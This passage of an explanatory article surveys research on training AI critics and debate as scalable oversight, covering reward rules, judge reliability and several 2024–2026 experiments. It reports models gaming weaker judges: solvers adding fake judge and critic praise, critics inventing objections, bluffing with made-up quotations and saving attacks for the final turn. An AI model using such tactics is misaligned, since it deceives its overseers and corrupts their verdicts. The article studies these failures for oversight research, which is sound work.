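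To solve this, they trained the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic received a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In the second, it received 1 if the revised answer was right and another 0.2 for correctly judging the original. A penalty in the second stage kept it from drifting too far from what it had learned in the first.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the solver got 36.9% right without a critic and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. Most of that improvement didn't depend on rewarding verdicts, since the best earlier method, which rewards the critic only for the corrected answer, reached 46.1%. The two methods differed more on verdicts, with the two-stage critic correctly judging 82.8% of the original answers and the earlier method 69.3%. When Xi and colleagues removed both the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage,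 correct verdicts fell to 77.7% and correct revisions to 47.3%.

*ReCrit* (2026) addresses the problem of aggressive critics more directly. Its largest penalty is for turning a right answer wrong, and its largest reward is for fixing a wrong one. It gives a small reward when a right answer stays right and a small penalty when a wrong one stays wrong. This last penalty has to be small, or the critic might learn to demand changes blindly on problems that are too hard for the solver.

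Luck also makes the reward noisy. If a critique leads to a right answer 60% of the time, a critic rewarded on a single revision gets nothing for it the other 40%. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* reduces this noise by sampling several revisions and basing the reward on how many are right. Even then, a critic can be rewarded for a useless critique if the solver only needed a second try. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is right and the critique is relevant and useful.

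### Paying for the right verdict

A critic can learn to give correct verdicts without learning to give useful criticism. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (*RefCritic*, 2025) first trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate about 10,000 critiques whose verdicts were correct. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), this raised the share of correct verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the model solving the problems improved only from 14.4% correct on its first try to 15.0% after reading the critiques. The critic often reached a correct verdict through bad reasoning, and it tended to say where an error was without explaining how to fix it.

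Critics can also find bugs that a classifier misses. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers that only predicted whether somebody had planted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time.

Tang and colleagues therefore reward both the verdict and the correction. The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict. If it correctly says a solution is wrong, it also earns the fraction of several revised solutions that are right. It can earn up to 2 for identifying a wrong solution, but only 1 for approving a right one. If an objection fixes a wrong answer 20% of the time, as assumed earlier, the critic earns more on average by objecting when it is at least 46% sure the solution is wrong. The threshold would be 50% if only verdicts were rewarded, so the correction bonus makes the critic only slightly more willing to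 object.

The training data started with about 120,000 mathematics problems, before removing those that the solver got right in all or none of eight attempts. Each remaining problem contributed at most one right and one wrong solution, because a critic that sees mostly wrong solutions could earn a high reward by objecting to everything.

The table shows the percentage of revised answers that were right at each stage of training, with two different solvers.

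| Critic's training | Weaker solver, AIME 2025 | Stronger solver, AIME 2025 | Stronger solver, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4 | 49.1 | 67.6 |
| Imitation only | 15.0 | 51.3 | 71.4 |
| Then paid for verdicts | 18.5 | 55.1 | 73.5 |
| Then paid for verdicts and corrections | 21.2 | 56.3 | 72.8 |

Rewarding corrections clearly helped the weaker solver but made little difference to the stronger one. Some of the weaker solver's improvement may come from the extra training in the last stage. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or so could be chance.

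Rewarding critics for their verdicts also rewards one that gives a flawed proof the right score but makes up the errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses this with a second model that checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar checker to reward a critic for agreeing with both an expert's verdict on the proof and the expert's analysis of it.

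*AdvancedMathBench* then runs the trained critic eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if all eight runs do. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a subtle flaw and the runs are independent, at least one of the eight will find it 94% of the time. But if each run also has a 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, the system will reject about a third of sound proofs. In the actual test, the system scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, well ahead of GPT-5.5.

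### Paying when nobody knows the right answer

Summaries and conversations have no answer key, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) scores each critique by whether a judge model prefers the revised answers to the original. Each critique leads to five revisions. The judge compares each revision with the original twice, once in each order, because models can favour whichever answer comes first. The critic's reward is the share of the ten comparisons that the revisions win, with ties counting as half.

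Yu and colleagues also trained critics in the more usual way, by having the same judge pick the better of two critiques. They tested both methods on conversation, summarising, question answering, mathematics and code, with GPT-4 comparing the answers. For one 7-billion-parameter critic, the revised answers won 70.8% of comparisons before training, 72.3% after training on the judge's assessments of the critiques, and 81.1% after training on its assessments of the revisions. It may be easier to judge whether an answer has improved than whether a criticism is sound.

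AI models served as judges in both training and testing, so the judges may share a bias toward longer or more confident answers. Yu and colleagues partly addressed this by using ten tests scored against known answers or by running the code, and their method also beat the usual one on those.

### Paying for a claim that somebody has checked

*RLAC* (2025) rewards its critic for finding a real flaw, without waiting for a revision. The critic names one specific way the output breaks a requirement, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input that makes a program fail. An outside validator, such as a fact-checking system or a program that runs tests, checks only that claim. If the claim is correct, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the output gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

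Checking one claim can be enough to judge an output, because an output is fully correct only if it meets every requirement. If the critic always finds the weakest point, the validator doesn't need to check the rest. The writer and the critic train together, so the critic has to keep looking for new weaknesses as the writer improves. Debate training also sets two models against each other, but in debate the critic has to persuade a judge.

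In one *RLAC* experiment, models wrote eight-sentence biographies and the validator checked only disputed facts against Wikipedia. Training with about 77,000 checks raised an 8-billion-parameter model's share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training took about 439,000 checks and produced 86.7%. For code, *RLAC* averaged 56.6 on nine benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran every available test and 55.1 with no extra training. *RLAC* used 97.5% fewer test runs than that method, but much of the saving came from training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. It ran roughly a quarter as many tests per problem.

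The result depended on the validator. When the researchers replaced its decisions with random ones, a smaller model's share of correct facts fell slightly below its starting level. With a frozen critic, the share of correct facts still rose to 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% with a critic that kept learning, but the writer had learned to avoid criticism by writing less. Its biographies contained about 18 correct facts on average, compared with 22 when the critic kept learning.

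Even the critic that kept learning raised many false alarms. By the sixteenth round of training, about 60% of the facts it challenged were correct. It has to challenge something every time and faces no penalty for being wrong, so false alarms become more common as the writer improves. They do little harm here because the validator rejects them before anyone acts on them, but a critic trained this way would suit someone poorly if they had to investigate every challenge themselves.

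### One false objection under each rule

Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of six and a customer needs 40 pens. The solver correctly answers that the customer must buy seven packs. The critic objects that the answer should be six, because 40 divided by 6 is 6.67 and this should be rounded down. The table shows what the critic earns if the solver keeps its answer or changes it to six, and what the critic would have earned by approving the solution.

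| Payment rule | Solver keeps seven | Solver changes to six | Critic approves instead | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings (McAleese and colleagues) | Depends on raters | Depends on raters | Depends on raters | Raters who can spot a false objection |
| Revised answer is right | 1 | 0 | 1 | Known right answers |
| Change in correctness | 0 | −1 | 0 | Known right answers |
| Bonus for fixing errors | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Known right answers |
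| Revised answer plus verdict (Xi and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | Known right answers |
| Verdict plus corrections (Tang and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Known right answers |
| Judge prefers the revision (Yu and colleagues) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | About 0.5 | A judge who recognises better answers |
| Checked claim (*RLAC*) | 0 | 0 | Not possible | A validator for each claim |

The three rules that reward the critic only for the corrected answer don't penalise a false objection that the solver ignores. If the solver accepts false objections 40% of the time, the bonus for fixing errors gives the critic an average reward of 0.12 for objecting and 0.2 for approving, so the critic has only a weak incentive not to object. Training the solver to reject bad advice would weaken that incentive further.

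The judge could even reward the critic for the false objection. If the solver keeps its answer of seven but adds a clear explanation of why six packs are too few, the judge may prefer the new version every time and give the critic a reward of 1. CriticGPT's method is at its weakest here because the solution is correct, so human raters would have no planted bug to guide them. *RLAC*'s validator only has to multiply six by six to calculate that six packs hold 36 pens.

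Checking critics against known right answers can also miss real flaws. Suppose the solver had reached seven by dropping the remainder and adding a spare pack. That method would wrongly recommend seven packs for 36 pens. A critic that marked the solution wrong for this reason would have found a real flaw, but a rule that checks only the final answer would not reward the verdict. A proof has no final number to check, and Tang and colleagues left proofs out of their training data. *DeepSeekMath-V2* and *AdvancedMathBench* can train on proofs only because experts have graded them.

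*RLAC* doesn't need a complete answer key, but somebody must be able to check each claim separately. That works for claims about a date or a failing program, and it would have worked for claims about Wirecard's trust accounts. It works less well for a claim that an argument is misleading as a whole, or that a design will cause trouble in five years.

A developer doesn't need a critic for problems with known answers, but hopes that a critic trained on them will also be useful where nobody knows the answer. Xi and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter critic on two sets of problems it had not trained on. On simple word problems, the solver's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7%, compared with 85.1% for the best earlier method. On harder questions that required applying theorems, it rose from 19.4% to 21.4%, compared with 21.1% for the earlier method. Rewarding verdicts therefore added almost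 nothing on the harder set, where the solver most needed help.

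## Experiments that train debate opponents

Most of the critics described so far were rewarded based on a known right answer or a claim that somebody could check. Researchers propose debate for tasks that have neither, so a debating critic is rewarded for persuading a judge. Early attempts to train debaters did not clearly make judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, on two-choice questions about long texts, but a debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In 2026 researchers began letting the first debater choose its own answer and measuring whether its answers improved.

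### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In the Google DeepMind experiment mentioned earlier, published by Kenton and colleagues in August 2026, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash played both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that received no training during the experiment. The judge alone could solve about two thirds of the problems. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a future AI might surpass the people or older models that supervise it. Every problem had a known answer, but the debate runs used these answers only to measure progress.

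The solver's reward was r, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's was 1 − r. When six votes favoured the solver, the critic could raise its reward from 0.25 to 0.375 by winning over one of them. The critic therefore had a reason to raise a small doubt even if most votes still went against it. A rule that rewarded only the majority winner would have given the critic nothing for that extra vote.

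Both players could reason before replying, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the solver. In the baseline, the same judge read the solution and voted without hearing from a critic. The other method rewarded the solver for matching the known answer, to show roughly how well it could do with perfect feedback.

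### How the solver fooled the judge without a critic

In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. It learned to write in an authoritative tone, skip steps and declare problems flawed. It also added fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge checked less and less, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

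In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would be typed first after lunch. But letter 9 could also arrive later or have been typed already, so the right answer is 704. The real judge accepted the solver's answer. In its text, the solver had called the problem an "easy win" and included remarks from an imaginary critic who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic.

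### Judge reliability and accuracy

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with a correlation score that is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, for a score of about 0.69. If the solver then learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 69 of the right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. The judge's score would fall to about 0.33. The solver's average reward would rise from 0.69 to 0.93, because the judge would accept 93 solutions instead of 69, even though no more of them were right.

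The judge's score fell steadily in the baseline, which had no critic, but stayed stable for much longer with one. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when known answers set the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with known answers.

The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than the fact that, after the peak, accuracy declined in the baseline but held steady with debate. The 72.6% figure makes the baseline look better than it is, because it uses the peak accuracy from each run, and a developer without known answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

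Slower training may explain some of debate's advantage. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes more slowly would take longer to learn how to fool the judge. But slow training probably isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed level instead of falling after both players seemed to stop improving. When the researchers matched solvers and critics from different points in training, the solver seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through, and the critic even earlier.

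The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate really reached a higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is too high, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

### What the critic learned

Critics used two main strategies against the standard judge. They pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. They also raised the quibbles over wording described earlier, which rarely won a majority.

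The default instructions told the critic to be an "honest broker", confirm correct solutions and ignore minor issues. Early in training it often conceded. But the reward rule favored objections, and by late in training the critic rarely conceded and behaved just like one instructed to attack.

One late critique invented an objection to a correct solution. The problem was to find the values of x that make three logarithms a geometric sequence, and the solver correctly gave 64 and 1/4. It separately checked whether the first term could be zero. The critic called this check contradictory and said the solver had not proved that there were no other answers. The judge worked through the algebra, found the check sound and ruled for the solver.

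Rewards also overrode bad instructions. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong but convincing answers. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in its solution. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, because right answers were easier to defend. Its peak accuracy was about the same as that of a solver with normal instructions.

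A critic instructed to mislead did not become more honest in the same way. With a weakened judge, it kept making up arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge often believed it. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic. These were mild tests, because a model that follows a deceptive instruction may be easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

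### Limits on the critic's length

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They point out that the critic also benefits from going second, because it can tailor its objections to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for any objection.

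If the critic always wins, the solver also stops learning. Right and wrong solutions both lose all eight votes and earn zero, so the solver gets no more reward for being right. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited the critic's text shown to the judge to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's reasoning, which the judge did not see, had no limit. All three limits produced similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, although the solver's accuracy remained stable. The researchers did not test limits above 150 words.

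A short critique can be enough to refute a solution that depends on one bad step. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the solver's value required an equation to have three positive solutions when it had only one. The judge checked this and rejected the answer.

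A word limit may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtler mistake. Zatarra needed 101 pages to set out its case against Wirecard, and some flaws in a large program appear only when a reader compares several distant parts of the code. A critic limited to 150 words might do better to raise a simple quibble than to start an explanation it can't finish. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to fool the judge unless the designer restricts them, and they would like to find a restriction that still allows detailed arguments.

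### Weaker judges and the right to reply

To see whether debate could make up for a worse judge, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, such as invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the problem. Most of its valid objections were about simple copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, and its verdicts became less reliable than the standard judge's.

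When the solver could reply to the critic, the solver trained under the weakened judge became almost as accurate as one trained under the standard judge without a reply. The reply made no difference with the standard judge. In one exchange, the critic couldn't find a mistake and vaguely urged the judge to examine the solver's calculus. The solver replied that the calculation was standard and explained why it held, and the judge ruled correctly.

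The replies were often unpleasant, and solvers began using bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had both sides' arguments. The solver can easily expose a false quotation because the judge can check the original text.

### Payment for the true verdict

The critic's reward in debate depends on votes against the solver, so a designer might prefer to reward it for helping the judge reach the truth. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a solver that no longer changed. They rewarded the critic when the judge accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one, but the critic improved only slowly.

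The critic learned slowly because it had difficulty persuading the judge, not because it couldn't recognise mistakes. In a separate run, the researchers rewarded the critic for its own verdict, without involving the judge, and it learned to classify solutions reasonably well. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or been too inconsistent for the critic to learn which arguments worked, but they did not investigate further.

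A critic that knows more than the judge is therefore useful only if the judge can follow its argument. But knowing more still seems necessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested untrained debaters and found that a critic helps only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone.

This payment rule also requires knowing the right answers, and the DeepMind experiment did not test whether a critic trained this way would help with unsolved problems.

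### A critic that won with spurious objections

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with less reassuring results for the judge. The solver and critic were both versions of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was a weaker model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Training with the critic improved the solver's answers more than training without one, but less than training with known answers. However, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

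In the four-turn version, the critic learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same kind of attack also worked on a stronger judge, but it took longer.

The solver could keep improving even if most of its answers lost, because its training depended on which of them did better. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It rejects most right answers, but on average they still earn the solver three times as much reward as wrong ones. Such a judge may be acceptable to a developer who will discard the critic, as DeepMind intends to, but it would be no use to somebody who wanted to rely on its verdicts.

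Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to task difficulty. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems that Wells and colleagues used and judge most solutions correctly. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words. The DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models, and adjusted all of the model's internal settings during training.

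Length may matter as much as difficulty. The critic in the Qwen experiment could write several times more than DeepMind's longest limit allowed, and DeepMind's critic dominated the game when it had no limit. The two experiments therefore agree more than their headline results suggest, because in both, a critic that could write enough learned to exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues reported only one run for each setting, so chance could also account for some of the difference.

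The experiments suggest two changes to the debate rules. The critic could receive a large penalty if the solver shows its objection is spurious, which would give it a stake in its claims. Both sides could also submit their final statements at the same time, so neither could save an attack for the end. The penalty would still depend on the judge recognising which objections are spurious.

### The best of many arguments

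Training debaters is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to predict its effects. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the group used models it had not trained to generate many solutions and critiques, then selected the most successful ones. The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both sides and a weaker open model as the judge.

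Suppose two solutions each face three critiques. The judge's confidence in the first solution is 90%, 80% or 10%, depending on which critique it reads. Its confidence in the second is 60%, 50% or 50%. The first solution wins if the critic chooses at random, averaging 60% to 53%, but the second wins by 50% to 10% if the critic always uses its best critique. Arcadia Alignment did this with 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, for about $500 per question. It then checked how often the winning solution was right.

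With no critic, selecting the programming solutions that the judge liked produced more convincing but less accurate answers. Adding a critic reversed this. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further on programming and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Letting the solver think for longer instead produced smaller gains on programming and the puzzles, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit of debate.

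An ordinary critic told to attack worked about as well as one that chose its best attack from ten attempts. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary tests, in which a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

A difference in method could explain the conflict. Arcadia Alignment's procedure picks the best solution to each question separately, so the solver never learns a trick that works on every question. Training can teach such tricks. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. A critic that never changes may be enough only until the solver learns how to beat it. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its main results come from only 28 questions and that noise could hide small effects of a better critic.

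One of its examples shows how a critic can win with a bad argument for a correct conclusion. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbouring points, the program's formula gave 6. A weaker critique also gave 6, and the judge remained 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. Both 6 and 4 are wrong. The correct number is 5, because the walker takes one step to the first point, one back to the centre, and three more on average to reach the other point.

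### Self-play without an opponent

Some developers train a model on its own judgements, with no critic. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this with small Qwen3 models on school mathematics. The model wrote several answers, judged each one, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou told the model to answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low.

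After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%. Only about 20% of its answers were right, both before and after training. The wrong answers also became more convincing to other models. Zhou had models from three developers judge the wrong answers, and they unanimously accepted 55% of them. Training against all three judges at once made the problem worse, because the model learned to satisfy them all.

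A judge can overstate a model's accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong, so the danger is greatest on problems the model usually gets wrong. The limit is 80 percentage points at 20% accuracy and 16 points at 84%. When Zhou let the model reason first, its starting accuracy was 84% and the judge overstated its accuracy by about 9 points.

Instructing the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's fixed most of the problem. The judge then accepted only 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou asked it to recalculate and reject anything doubtful. Rewarding the model for matching an answer the judge had worked out without seeing the model's also prevented the inflation.

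But this method needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made the smallest judge less reliable, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. DeepMind's judge could solve only about two thirds of its mathematics problems, so with this method it would often have rejected correct answers to the rest. The solver would get little reward for surpassing its supervisor, though debate is meant to handle solvers that do. Zhou describes debate as a separate, complementary method and did not test it.

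### Work without an answer key

All of the 2026 training experiments and Arcadia Alignment's tests used problems with known answers. The researchers needed the answers to tell when a judge had been fooled. They hope to eventually use debate for work such as open-ended research, good writing, or code that is easy to maintain, where a persuasive bad argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one. A judge can check a mathematical argument by redoing the calculation, but has no equivalent way to check whether an essay is insightful.

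Mathematics may have made the judge's task harder in one respect, though. DeepMind's judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. Even after the critic exposed a bad step, the judge might have to solve the whole problem to know how to vote. If the judge could reject a solution for its reasoning, it would need to check only the disputed step, as in debate theory.

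The solver and judge also came from the same family of models. A person judging a far more capable system might make different mistakes from the ones these critics learned to exploit. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate kept their judge reliable, or why the solver's accuracy levelled off below the accuracy reached by training with known answers.

For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues propose keeping a more powerful model out of training and using its verdicts in place of correct answers. Zhou's results suggest that such a model could make the same mistakes as the judge, so a debate experiment could appear to succeed while both were wrong. A judge three and a half times the size of the model being trained still accepted 77% of that model's wrong answers after self-play.

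## Tests of whether judges can tell good criticism from bad

A payment rule rewards the wrong critics if the judge's verdicts are wrong. Researchers can study the judge separately by using critics that don't learn during the experiment and comparing the judge's verdicts with and without their criticism.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer and nobody opposes it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that debate made judges more accurate than consultancy did. Elasky and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so the debaters may have helped mainly by finding the relevant passage. Kenton and others, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024),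 also tested mathematics, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these problems, and judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone.

The rules of these experiments may also have favoured debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. A model that chose its own answer would usually be wrong less often.

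### Critics that may agree

In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues published an experiment in which a model proposed a solution to a problem and a second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker judge read the problem, the solution and the arguments, then ruled on whether the solution was correct. No information was hidden, and neither model was assigned an answer to defend. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one.

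The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for right answers and another for wrong answers, then averages the two. A judge that accepts every answer scores poorly. If 60% of the answers are right, its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In the table, "wrongly accepted" is the share of all answers that were wrong but that the judge accepted. "Judge checked" is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

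| Critic and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrongly accepted, no critic | Wrongly accepted, with critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% | 8.7% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% | 8.3% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% | 18.5% | 100% | 100% |
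| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, wrong acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrong rejections hardly changed. The fall is larger as a share of wrong answers, because most answers were right. In the top row, about a quarter of the answers were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly 61% of those without a critic and 33% with one.

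Allowing the critic to agree did not make it reliable. Depending on the pair, wrong answers that the critic endorsed made up 7% to 20% of all answers. The critic raised false objections to under 2% of puzzle answers, but to 3% to 11% of code answers. Elasky and colleagues suggest that an invented account of how a program runs can sound plausible to a judge that can't run the program, whereas a false rule for a puzzle conflicts with the examples. In one case, the critic skipped a step when tracing a correct program, then repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the error.

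Some judges may do better still if the two sides try to settle their disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the opposing models. Compared with debate, this approach raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered the accuracy of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%.

### When the judge checks the criticism

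Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone, and that the judge must check the criticism instead of summarising it.

One programming problem shows how a judge can find an error by checking a critic's claim. The program had to build a tree from a given number of points so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given total. With three points, the total can't be less than 5, but the program accepted 3. Without a critic, the judge tested the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic stated the correct minimum, the judge tried three points with a total of 3, which neither debater had tested, and found the error.

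The gpt-oss judge ignored an equally useful objection to another program. The critic correctly said that the program failed when the input was 0. The judge drew up a table of test results as if the program had a special rule for 0, which it didn't, and declared the program correct with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the two conditions is limited. Both held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either would be enough alone. The judges' scores in the successful pairs also ended up within 3 points of the critics' own scores, as they would if the judges had copied the critics. Elasky and colleagues found signs of real checking in the transcripts, but they relied on another AI model's ratings, which no person had verified.

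How much a critic helps also depends on how good the judge is alone. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the top row with a model as large as the critic, and the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they kept the original judge but simplified its prompt, the gain fell to 7.3. In both cases the score without a critic rose, while the score with one barely changed. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and look for a failing example, which sometimes led it to invent one. About half of the 14-point gain therefore came from instructions that made the judge worse at working alone.

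### One critique is enough for a verdict

Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of answers whether it read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's first statement. For the larger Qwen models, the short version cost about $21 for the whole set of programming problems, and the full debate cost $58.

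In the DeepMind training experiment, by contrast, a right of reply helped when the judge was weak. That critic had learned to bluff, so the solver had false claims to expose. Elasky and colleagues used critics that hadn't been trained to win, and they don't claim that replies are useless in training.

A faulty answer key can make a judge look worse than it is. In earlier experiments by Elasky and colleagues on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, debate appeared to raise the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions from 30%, when it saw only the solution, to 90%. They traced the increase to flaws in the benchmark. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten, the judge agreed, and the test marked all three wrong. An automated review found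 at least one flaw in 57% of the tasks. A critic paid according to such tests could earn money by predicting their mistakes.

### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people with AI models as judges of debates on factual questions. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies. One true statement was that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government only funded research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

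Among 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, who defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Sixteen of them switched to the true statement and 18 switched away, so their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate.

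The debate group started lower, which left it more room to improve. The gap between the two groups' final scores is small enough to be due to chance, so the better evidence for debate is that many more judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one than the reverse. Judges in the debate group still did only modestly better than a coin toss.

The paper's title overstates the results for AI models, which were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models already had the facts, so debate could give them less new information than it gave people. Claude's score after debate was still far above the human score.

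Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a false belief about the technology, to imitate mistaken people. Debate corrected some of these judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the true statement 4% of the time before the debate and 20% afterwards, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%. The researchers had told the judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that kept its false belief may have been playing its assigned role.

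### Panels of judges

Panels helped people more than they helped AI models. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%, a gain of only two groups. Some participants also discussed the debate in small groups after reading it, but this hardly changed their accuracy, which ended at about 62%.

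Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 90% with nine. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 70% of the time. AI judges are closer to making the same mistakes than to making independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the errors of such models still overlapped when they all received the same prompt.

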